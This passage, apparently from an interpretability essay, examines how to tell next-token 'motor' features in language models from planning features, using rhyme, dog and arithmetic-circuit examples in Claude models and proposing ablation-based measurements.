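The next-token rule groups the rhyme feature with the feature for the concept of a limit, although the rhyme's word appears within ten tokens in 85 percent of cases. It also groups the dog feature with the "Los Angeles" feature. Looking ten tokens ahead separates both pairs, but the rates need a baseline. In the passages about dogs, one of the dog feature's listed tokens appears within ten tokens of a random position 46 percent of the time. The rate where the feature is active is 51 percent, so it is little evidence of a plan.

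Researchers could again measure the feature's contribution more directly by removing it where it fires, letting the model continue, and comparing how often a listed word appears at each later position with and without the feature. Nearly all the difference should be at the next token for a motor feature, and at the end of the line for a rhyme plan. This takes far more compute than looking up the next token in a corpus, because the model has to write many continuations for each feature.

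Sorting features into two classes is still useful for some purposes. Someone who wants to know what a model represents but hasn't written would be right to keep the "rabbit" feature with the content features, since the next token doesn't reveal it. A count such as the 15 percent for Claude also needs a cutoff between the classes. But it would be a mistake to assume that non-motor features don't drive output, because a delayed plan drives later output.

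A two-way split also leaves out features that both promote a word and supply it to further computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it correctly completed with 27. The model's features for 4 + 5 push by default towards writing "9". When the context shows that the calculation continues, they also feed the circuits that use 9 to reach 27. In this example both effects fall on the same next token, so no measure of timing could separate them. Separating them would require comparing a feature's effect on the probability of "9" with its effect on the probability of "27".
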